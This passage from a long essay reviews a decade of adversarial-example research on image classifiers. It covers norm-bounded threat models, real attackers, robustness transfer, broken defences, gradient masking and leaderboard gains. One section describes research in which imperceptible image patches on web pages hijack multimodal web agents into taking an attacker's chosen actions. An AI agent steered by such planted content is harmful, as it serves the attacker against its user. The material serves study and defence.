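The effect is larger than the fall in accuracy suggests. If a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images is *a*, an attacker who draws *n* of them independently has a 1 − *a*ⁿ chance of finding at least one error. The table uses the accuracies Mądry and colleagues reported for their CIFAR-10 network, 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

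| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered images | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| Average number of images up to the first error | 21 | 8 |
| Chance of an error within ten images | 39% | 74% |

Against this attacker, the defended network is worse than the undefended one. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that one should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it lowers test accuracy.

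The critique also describes people fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a picture contains a hot dog, for fun. Users with no apparent expertise fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, and posted the results on Twitter. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the critique, concluded that developers should worry about crowds of internet trolls before sophisticated attackers.

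The test set attack is limited because it finds an error on some input, while many attackers need an error on a particular one. The phone thief has to get in with a face that isn't the owner's, and a malware author needs the detector to miss their program. Repeated attempts may also be impossible, since a social media site might ban a user after the first forbidden upload.

### Goodfellow's dissent

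Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors, who thought that a classifier with errors across more of the input space should be easier to attack, and the paper gives his view in a separate section. He argued that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether attackers can find the errors easily, use them repeatedly and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, gives one altered point for each image and step size. Together, these points have zero volume in the space of images, but an undefended model is very likely to misclassify them, and an attacker can compute them directly.

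He thought developers should choose a model by estimating the conditions it will meet. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × accuracy on ordinary inputs + p × accuracy under attack

Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by c percentage points and raises accuracy on attacked inputs by g points. It improves overall accuracy only if p, the fraction of inputs that are attacked, is greater than c/(c + g).

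Goodfellow's example came from a graph he had published with two other colleagues, which compared an undefended model with two defended ones under an L∞ attack. One defence, ALP, was the best choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. By the formula above, its gain under attack must have been about 13 times its loss on ordinary inputs. The other defended model was not the best choice at any value of p, even though it was more accurate than ALP on ordinary inputs and more robust than the undefended model.

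The same calculation gives a higher threshold for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 7.9 points and left it with 45.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD. If an undefended network scores zero under that attack, the defence reduces total errors when attackers supply more than about 15% of the images. That would be a very high share for most services. But the formula counts all errors equally, and an error that an attacker wants may do far more damage than an ordinary one. If it does ten times as much, the threshold falls to 1.7%.

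This is a good answer to the claim that lower test accuracy always means lower security. It doesn't answer the larger objection, because the accuracy under attack in these calculations is measured against one norm-bounded attack. If real attackers do something else, the gain g may be much smaller or even negative. For example, in an experiment on handwritten digits by Gilmer and colleagues, a leading defence failed against visible changes to the background.

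### The older research on spam

Researchers had studied attacks on real classifiers for a decade before the norm ball became popular. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) called it a misconception that the field began in 2014. They traced the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could fool a linear filter while leaving the message readable. In their account, deep-learning researchers independently rediscovered much that security researchers already knew.

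The early work followed an existing contest between spammers and defenders. Spammers misspelled words that filters looked for and added words common in honest emails. Around 2005 they began to put the message inside an attached image, where text filters couldn't read it. Defenders responded with software that recognised known spam images or extracted the text from new ones. The spammers then covered their images with random noise, and defenders trained classifiers on the visual features of these images. The noise was obvious, but that didn't matter to the spammers as long as people could still read the advert.

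Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by its goal, knowledge and capability. The capability includes a set of permitted changes, which depends on the application. For malware, one permitted change is to insert code that never runs. A norm ball is one such set, but researchers in the newer literature used it for nearly every problem, usually without asking whether it suited the application.

Gilmer and colleagues exempted much of this older work from their criticism. They praised a study by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who built a filter to resist the deliberate misspellings that real spammers were using. The filter would still have failed in the worst case, but it protected users from an attack that was common at the time.

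The older tradition only partly supports the critics. Biggio and Roli recommended white-box attacks to find out how badly a system could fail. They also wanted designers to anticipate attacks before releasing a system, because a designer who only reacts to known attacks can't stop new ones. On that view, the fact that nobody has yet used an attack is a weak reason to ignore it. But their method begins with a particular system and someone who wants to defeat it, a step most norm-bounded papers left out.

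### What attackers do in practice

At a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, participants from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". To check this for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

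The researchers then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers examined a small number of the others, they found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

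This sample can't settle whether real attackers compute gradients. It contained only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed a perturbation that made the detector confidently wrong. The incident database has a similar gap, because people can report only the attacks they notice. Near the end of their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the same question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

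Their description of Facebook's spam defences suggests another reason attackers may not bother with adversarial examples. Fooling one neural network is a small part of defeating the system, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The outer layers block large-scale attacks, such as attempts to learn the system's behaviour by sending it many queries. Deep learning is most useful at the innermost layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which part of a message caused a rejection.

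Attackers also have to consider cost, which researchers usually measure by the number of queries, but this measure can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. If working time costs more than queries, the third-placed team may have had the cheaper attack. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only three of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 gave any cost in dollars, and none of those three counted human labour.

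Surveys of people who build machine-learning systems give similar results. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations. All said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to deal with adversarial attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but only five people described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of these cases involved misleading inputs. In one, job applicants sent spam to improve their chances. The other two were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate.

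Practitioners who dismissed misleading inputs as a threat mostly said that an attacker couldn't reach the system's inputs, or that the attack made no sense for their application. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about this access. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both inspect the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could inspect the model.

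Outsiders could often make either very few queries or an unlimited number. Of eleven published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues considered, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. That figure understates how practical the attacks are, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works where 10,000 are allowed. About 24% of respondents permitted at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for any of these eight attacks. Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often too generous to the attacker, but that every kind of attack they studied is possible against some systems in use.

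The evidence has not changed much since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting intruders in computer networks, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues to say that there is no concrete case of an intruder using gradients. The errors could still be dangerous, because an attacker can find some of them without gradients, though more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes, keep the best ones and repeat.

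The finding that criminals don't compute gradients matters less for AI safety than for ordinary security, because a training process exploits a reward model without first deciding, as a spammer would, whether the attack is worth the effort.

### Small changes that steer web agents

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that a realistic scenario for the standard rules might appear later. The best candidate now is an attack on web agents, programs that view web pages with a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) and click and type for a user. For example, a seller on a shopping site might alter a product photograph so that customers' agents choose that product. Human customers also see the photograph, so the seller has a reason to make the change hard to notice.

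*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) tested attacks on agents with 200 tasks in a realistic web environment. In each task, an attacker whose goal differs from the user's controls a piece of text or an image that the agent encounters, and the attack succeeds if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), imperceptible changes to less than 5% of a page's pixels succeeded 67% of the time. In some configurations, agents that spent more computation on reflecting or comparing possible actions were easier to mislead. The tests began when the agent encountered the altered content, so the 67% figure doesn't account for the chance that an agent never visits the page.

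Later work made the attacks more realistic. *MIP against Agent* (2025) studied malicious image patches aimed at agents that operate a whole computer. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, observed that fooling the model doesn't guarantee control of the browser. The altered image has to compete with everything else on the page and still work when the page's appearance changes, and the software around the model has to turn its answer into the intended click. Han and colleagues designed local image changes with these steps in mind and evaluated them on 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a test environment. This partly addresses Apruzzese and colleagues' complaint that researchers attack models in isolation.

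The shopping scenario still differs from the standard problem in several ways.

| | Standard norm-bounded problem | Seller attacking a web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | Random test image | Any photograph the seller chooses |
| Goal | Any wrong label | One particular action |
| Area under control | Whole input | Part of the page |
| Limit on changes | Fixed Lp distance | People must not become suspicious |

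The last row matters most. Customers have never seen the original photograph, so the altered one only has to look like an ordinary product picture. The seller could change the lighting, background or whole composition. In the 2018 taxonomy, this is a non-suspicious input. Strict indistinguishability would matter only if somebody could compare the two versions, and even then a program with the original could detect a change to a single pixel. The narrow claim that no known attacker needs an indistinguishable perturbation therefore still holds.

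The broader claim that small perturbations have little to do with security is harder to defend than it was in 2018. Someone who knocks over a stop sign gains nothing by leaving human drivers unaffected, but a seller who wants to influence an AI agent through a web page must avoid putting off the people who see the same page. A small perturbation suits that purpose well. The seller can also make any small change to the photograph on the page, so an agent that fails under such changes isn't safe from the seller.

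These attacks still usually need either the model's gradients or a similar model on which to prepare the image, a requirement that is easier to meet when developers have published the weights. Attackers may again have an easier method, since text on a page can also mislead an agent. But visible text may alert a human reader, so the easier method has less of an advantage here than it did with the stop sign. The results above come from researchers' experiments and don't show that criminals have adopted the technique.

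Gilmer and colleagues had said that if such a scenario appeared, they would want practical work based on experiments in that setting rather than a broad study of hypothetical cases. For web agents, that means measuring whether an attacker can cause a purchase or a click on a realistic page and how many of the user's ordinary tasks a defence would disrupt, neither of which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 measures.

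## Does robustness inside the ball carry over to attacks outside it?

Cropping a pirated video of a boxing match changes it far more than the usual budgets allow. Training a classifier against small changes could still help if networks that are robust inside the norm ball also tended to withstand other changes. The argument from necessity can't show this, because it only rules out models that fail inside the ball, so the question needs experiments. Most have found that little robustness carries over from the usual L∞ ball, and in some, training inside the ball made networks less robust outside it.

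### Closeness and similarity

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that closeness in the norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity, because some pictures that look like the original lie outside the ball and some pictures inside it do not look like the original. If the norm measured what people see, one might expect robustness inside the ball to carry over to attacks outside it.

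The one-pixel shift that Gilmer and colleagues described refutes the first claim. In a 32 × 32-pixel picture whose left half is black (0) and right half is white (1), moving the edge one pixel to the right changes all three colour values of 32 pixels by 1. The L2 distance between the two pictures is √96, or about 9.8, and the L∞ distance is 1, which is about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. Raising the budget enough to include the shift doesn't help, because an L∞ ball with a radius of 1 contains every possible picture.

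Real photographs behave similarly. Sharif and colleagues found that two slightly shifted and rotated CIFAR-10 images were at L∞ distances of at least 0.87 from the originals. A better measure is hard to find. The structural similarity index, an established measure of image quality with a maximum of 1, was only 0.36 for a photograph of a horse and its slightly transformed copy, but 0.89 for two pictures of different animals.

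To test the second claim, they asked 399 people to give small images one of ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images designed to mislead people as well as the network. The images in the last two groups were about the same distance from the originals. The table shows how often each group gave the original label.

| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered | Designed to fool the network | Designed to fool both |
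|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | About 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These results are weaker evidence against the usual ball than they may seem. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller budgets, so the assumption that the label stays the same may still hold at 8/255. But a ball that small leaves out the one-pixel shift and many other changes people would barely notice.

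### The digit classifier outside its ball

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was a natural test case because in 2018 nobody had yet broken it within its L∞ budget of 0.3, despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues attacked it under a different rule, which required only that the image still clearly show the original digit.

Their first attack changed only the background, defined as pixels more than two steps (horizontal plus vertical) from any pixel brighter than 0.7. Letting those pixels take any value reduced the network's accuracy to zero. The second attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the network still gave the right answer. It needed no access to the weights or training data and took a median of six tries.

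These changes were large under every norm. A ball big enough to include the background changes would also include digits of other classes, so Gilmer and colleagues thought better defences under the standard rules were unlikely to stop such attacks.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, had already fooled the same network with less conspicuous changes. The Mądry group had held a public competition to attack it, in which nobody could change a pixel by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen dropped this limit and used the elastic-net attack, which adds a term to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

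c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The term β‖δ‖₁ favours changes concentrated on a few pixels. The attack images were prepared on three undefended networks and then submitted to the defended one. At one setting, 99.6% of the attacks succeeded, with an average L1 distance of 58. PGD needed a budget of 0.8 and an average L1 distance of 271 to reach a similar rate, 99.9%.

Sharma and Chen described the distortion as minimal, but they judged this from sample images, which came from a weaker setting that succeeded only 39.9% of the time. An L1 distance of 58 is also well above 19.9, the smallest distance between different digits in Goodfellow's comparison. The experiment shows clearly that the network's robustness was specific to L∞, but it is less clear that a person would overlook all the successful changes.

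Training with a larger L∞ budget did not solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with a budget of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unaltered digits, the same as if it had labeled every digit "1".

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined a network of this kind and found a likely reason for its narrow robustness. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold close to the budget. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so the threshold removes almost all the effect of adding at most 0.3 to each, but an attacker who raises a few of them to 0.9 gets past it. This thresholding suits L∞ attacks on black backgrounds and has little to do with recognising digits.

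The threshold also masked the gradient for L1 and L2 attacks, so the network appeared robust to them until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that don't use gradients.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested changes that a badly aimed camera could produce. Their attacker could rotate an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image up to 30 degrees and shift it up to three pixels in each direction. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

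| Network | Unaltered images | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | 98.7% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training | 80.2% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

On digits, adversarial training made the network much more vulnerable to shifts. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy against the worst combination of rotation and shift by about three percentage points but lowered accuracy in every other condition they tested. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that robustness to L∞ perturbations and robustness to rotations and shifts are "largely orthogonal". When they combined the two kinds of attack, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

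Like the standard defence, the standard attack carried over poorly. When PGD searched over the angle and shift instead of the pixel values, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy, while picking the worst of ten random transformations reduced accuracy to 20.1%. PGD follows the gradient, so it gets stuck on one of the many low peaks in the loss as the angle and shift vary. The evidence that PGD comes close to the worst point in an L∞ ball therefore doesn't apply to rotations.

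Networks can learn to resist these transformations by training on them. When Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, accuracy against the worst combination rose to 97.3% on MNIST and 69.2% on CIFAR-10.

### Training against several attacks at once

If robustness to one kind of attack doesn't carry over to others, training one network against every kind that matters will not always solve the problem. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some cases, resisting one attack requires relying on exactly the evidence that another can destroy.

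A numerical version of their example shows why. Suppose each input has one strong clue, which equals the correct label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues. Each weak clue averages 0.02 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 in that direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time.

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can reverse the average of every weak clue. Their sum then averages 200 in the wrong direction and has the correct sign only 2.3% of the time. The strong clue hardly changes. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong clue completely, but can shift the sum of the weak clues by only 2. A classifier that uses only the strong clue therefore resists the L∞ attack but fails under the L1 attack, and one that uses only the weak clues does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh proved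 that no classifier for this task can average better than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, the same as guessing.

The trade-off is less extreme on real images. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for L∞ and about 7.8 for L1, separately trained networks reached robust accuracies of 71.0% and 66.2%, each against the attack it had trained on. Without a trade-off, one network could reach 66.2% against an attacker who chooses the more damaging attack for each image. The best network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on both attacks reached 61.1%. The shortfall was much larger on MNIST, where separate networks do well against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. One network trained against all three had only 52% accuracy once they added attacks that don't use gradients, because it had learned the same threshold trick.

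A network that resists each attack separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that use part of the budget for rotation and shift and the rest for L∞ perturbation, for example half for each. These attacks reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, although the networks had been trained on both kinds of attack. Combining L1 and L∞ perturbations reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

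The computation needed for this kind of training grows in proportion to the number of attack types, and later methods try to avoid that. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes one method that picks an attack type at random for each training step, and another that more often picks the attacks the network is currently weakest against. The paper still calls trade-offs between types of robustness inherent, and notes that the second method takes a lot of computation when there are many attack types.

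*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews a wider range of approaches, including new training objectives, larger networks and groups of networks that vote, and concludes that the gains "remain limited". Researchers who propose a new method have a reason to judge earlier ones harshly, but this assessment agrees with the 2019 experiments and comes after seven more years of work.

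### When the label ought to change

All these experiments test changes that should not affect the label. A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and keep its label when the image has changed to show something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training inside a norm ball encourages this mistake. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but a network that is too invariant still classifies it as a 3.

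The researchers wrote a program that applies small rotations and shifts to training images of other classes, finds the one closest to the original image, and uses it to alter the original within an L∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

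One certified defence was proven to keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's images, it matched the original labels 96% of the time but human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but its assumption that the true label stays the same was false at this budget, so a standard robustness test would have counted many of these errors as successes.

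Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with a range of budgets to check whether the problem arose only because 0.4 is too large for MNIST. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered images than an undefended network did. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training reduced the problem, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

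They also explained why finding a better distance would not be an easy solution. Suppose that, under some distance, every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every new image correctly, by giving it the label of the closest example. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. This rules out a perfect distance as an easy solution, but an imperfect one could still be much better than a pixel norm.

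For colour photographs, the danger so far is mostly that problems may arise at larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues tested only digits, because MNIST was the only visual task on which networks had become robust in balls of substantial size. But they showed that replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph can take an L2 change no larger than that of imperceptible random noise. They also cite work in which an L∞ change of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. If researchers make networks robust at such budgets, high robust accuracy may mean that the networks fail to respond to changes in what the image shows.

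### Where some robustness does carry over

Some robustness does carry over. The CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained only on L1 attacks had 53.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks, compared with 0% for an undefended network. Most of those L∞ attacks lie far outside the L1 ball used in training, since changing all 3,072 values in an image by 4/255 gives an L1 distance of about 48. Transfer was much weaker in the other direction, as the network trained on L∞ attacks had only 16.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose either norm. How much robustness carries over therefore depends on the ball, and RobustBench's usual L∞ ball may be a poor choice if the goal is robustness to attacks outside it.

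*Generalist++* (2025) reports that its version of adversarial training consistently outperformed other versions on CIFAR images altered by natural disturbances such as blur or a change in brightness. This suggests that the choice of adversarial training method affects robustness to changes that weren't part of training. But the comparison is only among adversarially trained networks, so it can't show whether they do better than ordinary ones.

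A more ambitious approach keeps adversarial training but replaces the norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measures the distance between two images with LPIPS, which compares the activations they produce in a neural network, so two images can be close even if many pixel values differ. The attacker may make any change up to a fixed LPIPS distance, and the defender trains on the worst changes found. The paper claims that the resulting defences generalise to kinds of attack not used in training.

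This approach has the same structure as the standard problem, with a bounded attacker inside the training loop, so the methods developed for Lp balls were useful beyond them. But it works by replacing the pixel norm with a learned measure of similarity, and a high score inside an L∞ ball would not have produced the same benefit. An attacker might also fool the learned measure along with the classifier. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) moves further from the norm ball and proposes training against changes generated by a model of how the data vary.

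### What would settle the question

Most of these experiments compare one or two defended networks with an undefended one. They show that a network can be robust inside the L∞ ball without being robust outside it, but they don't show whether making a network more robust inside the ball tends to make it more robust outside. Testing this would require many networks with the same design, training data and accuracy on unaltered images, but different robust accuracy inside the ball. Without these controls, a network might do better both inside and outside the ball just because it is larger.

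They would then test all the networks on attacks that none had trained on, such as rotations, edited backgrounds and drawn lines, and have people label the altered images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) describes a benchmark that does part of this. It trains networks on L∞ attacks and tests them on 23 kinds of perturbation across six datasets. But twelve of the perturbations are AutoAttack's four attacks under three norms, and the other eleven are common disturbances that no attacker designed.

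If networks with 70% robust accuracy inside the ball consistently did much better against the unseen attacks than networks with 50%, the toy problem would have been useful for security, even if no real attacker ever stayed inside the ball. If the two groups did equally well, a higher leaderboard rank would be no reason to expect a system to be safer outside the ball.

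## Did a decade of work add up to progress?

The problem's fixed rules make it possible to check whether researchers increased robustness inside the norm ball, whatever that robustness is worth outside it. The record is mixed. Independent researchers broke most of the new defences they examined, often with small changes to existing attacks, but the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255 rose from about 46% in 2017 to almost 74% in 2024.

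### Defences broken in batches

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that breaking one defence rarely counts as a research contribution. Attack papers therefore usually break several and look for a shared fault. The table gives the counts from *AutoAdvExBench* for four such papers.

| Year | Attackers | What they attacked | Defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Carlini and Wagner | Methods for detecting adversarial examples | 10 |
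| 2018 | Athalye, Carlini and Wagner | Defences at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference | 8 |
| 2020 | Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry | Defences from the previous two years | 13 |
| 2022 | Croce and colleagues | Defences that adapt at prediction time | 9 |

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and is meant to reject altered images. It can look excellent in tests on images designed to fool only the classifier. But an attacker who knows about the detector can include its output in the loss and search for an image that fools both.

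The ICLR defences had a different fault, known as gradient masking. Carlini (2020) recalls in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that the vast majority did nothing to improve robustness. They made the loss so hard to optimise that standard attacks usually failed, but slightly modified attacks still found adversarial examples.

*On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) tested whether defences had improved since then. Its four authors picked thirteen that looked interesting and attacked each under the threat model it was claimed to resist. Carlini had expected the answer to be "undeniably" yes, but they broke all thirteen. The paper reports that under attack, the accuracy of most defences fell to that of a baseline model, so they hadn't improved robustness even partially.

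Ten of the thirteen papers had at least tried an adaptive attack, which Carlini considered a big improvement. But he was worried that the defences had failed for the same reason as before. Some papers argued at length that gradient masking did not explain their results, but he found that it did.

These counts don't give a failure rate, because the attackers chose which defences to test rather than sampling at random. By 2025, independent analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. That is a small share of the defences in the literature, but most of the others were never independently tested.

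AutoAttack made it possible to test many models in the same way. *RobustBench* plots the robust accuracy that papers reported for 54 CIFAR-10 models against their accuracy under AutoAttack, which was lower for almost all of them. This is a milder kind of failure, since a defence whose score falls by a few points still partly works.

AutoAttack can itself overestimate robustness. For one model, its black-box attack lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points, to 18.5%, after the white-box attacks had finished. Under the 2019 guidelines, a drop like that suggests gradient masking. When the RobustBench team ran the black-box attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell further, to 7.4%.

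### How a ripple hides the gradient

A classifier with a single input is enough to show how masking works. Let u be the change to one pixel value, with a budget of 0.10, and let the classifier give the correct answer, "cat", as long as its score is positive. Without a defence, the score is

s(u) = 1 − 15u

The slope is −15 everywhere, so the attacker raises the pixel value, and the label changes once u passes 0.067. Now suppose a defence adds a fine ripple:

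s(u) = 1 − 15u + 0.3 sin(100πu)

| Change u | Score without ripple | Score with ripple |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.055 | 0.175 | −0.125 |
| 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

At the original image, the slope is now about +79, so lowering the pixel value seems to lower the score. If PGD starts there with a step size of 0.01, it moves to −0.01. The slope at that point is about −109, so the next step goes back to 0, and the attack keeps alternating between the two points. Someone who used only this attack would conclude that the defence works.

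But the error at u = 0.10 is still there. The ripple has even added one at 0.055, where the undefended classifier was right.

The attacker can get around the ripple by averaging the slope over an interval 0.02 wide. The ripple completes a full cycle in that distance and cancels out, leaving the original slope of −15. With one pixel value, an attacker could also find the error by trying a few changes at random. An image with 3,072 values has far too many possible changes for random guessing to be reliable, so a masked gradient can hide errors from everyone who doesn't adapt the attack.

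### One paper, broken three times

The same problem continued years after the guidelines were published. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a paper accepted at a leading computer security conference that reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at an L∞ budget of 0.5. The uniform-grey check in the 2019 guidelines shows that no classifier can exceed 10% at that budget.

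The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%), and attributed this to the defence removing noise from the images. Carlini replied that, if so, leaving the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the ones the paper used.

He changed one line of the evaluation code, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. The authors then added a component that the paper had not described, and another one-line change broke the new version. After six weeks of correspondence and an appeal to the conference organisers, he published his account. The authors sent a third version later that month, and he broke it by disabling one line.

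The researchers disputed this account, saying they had left out the extra component for lack of space and that it wasn't fundamental to their method. The accuracy figure is impossible regardless of who was right about that.

This was not the only such case. A paper at the previous year's conference claimed that an attacker with a budget of 2.5 would succeed only about 30% of the time, even though a budget of 1 is enough to replace any image with any other.

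Carlini's 2020 essay gives three reasons why such papers pass peer review. Evaluating a defence well is difficult, especially for people without a background in security. There were too few qualified reviewers for the fifty to a hundred defence papers that each of the three main machine-learning conferences was receiving at a time. Researchers also have little incentive to attack their own defences thoroughly, because a successful attack would leave them with a negative result that nobody would publish.

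He thought reviewers made this worse by expecting a defence to work under every threat model. They rejected papers that made modest claims about a restricted attacker, which encouraged other researchers to claim more than they could support.

### The scores since 2017

Adversarial training has a much better record. According to *RobustBench*, the models that Mądry and colleagues trained have withstood many thorough evaluations, as have those trained with a 2019 variant called TRADES. TRADES adds a term that lets the developer balance accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. The models that later led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard also used adversarial training.

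The table shows robust accuracy over time at the usual L∞ budget. The 2019 figure comes from a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website. The later figures come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

| Year | Model | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
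| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| 2019 | Network trained with extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% | AutoAttack |
| 2023 | Network trained with synthetic images | | 70.7% | AutoAttack |
| 2023 | The same approach with a modified network | | 71.1% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |

The first row uses a weaker attack, so the true gain since 2017 is probably a little larger than the table shows. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, which partly answers Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that defended networks make more ordinary mistakes. Someone submitting unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong would need about 16 on average with the 2024 network, compared with 8 with the 2017 one.

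Robust models are still usually less accurate on unaltered images, though. *VanillaBench* compared them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found a substantial loss of accuracy. Some robust models matched or beat the ordinary reference network, but only for CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5.

The top of the table did not change after 2024. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' model as first on CIFAR-10. Researchers may have run out of improvements or lost interest in a benchmark where further gains had become very expensive. We can't tell which from the ranking, because it includes only submitted models.

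Progress on other datasets is harder to judge. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Carlini puts the robust accuracy claimed in the strongest papers at about 95%, up from 89.3% in 2017. RobustBench uses an L∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, half its budget for CIFAR-10, so scores on the two datasets can't be compared directly.

The leaderboard also doesn't show how much of the gain can be proved. It reports only upper bounds on robustness, because proofs often greatly underestimate how robust a model is. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, but that result is for a different norm and a different dataset.

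### New ideas, more images or larger networks?

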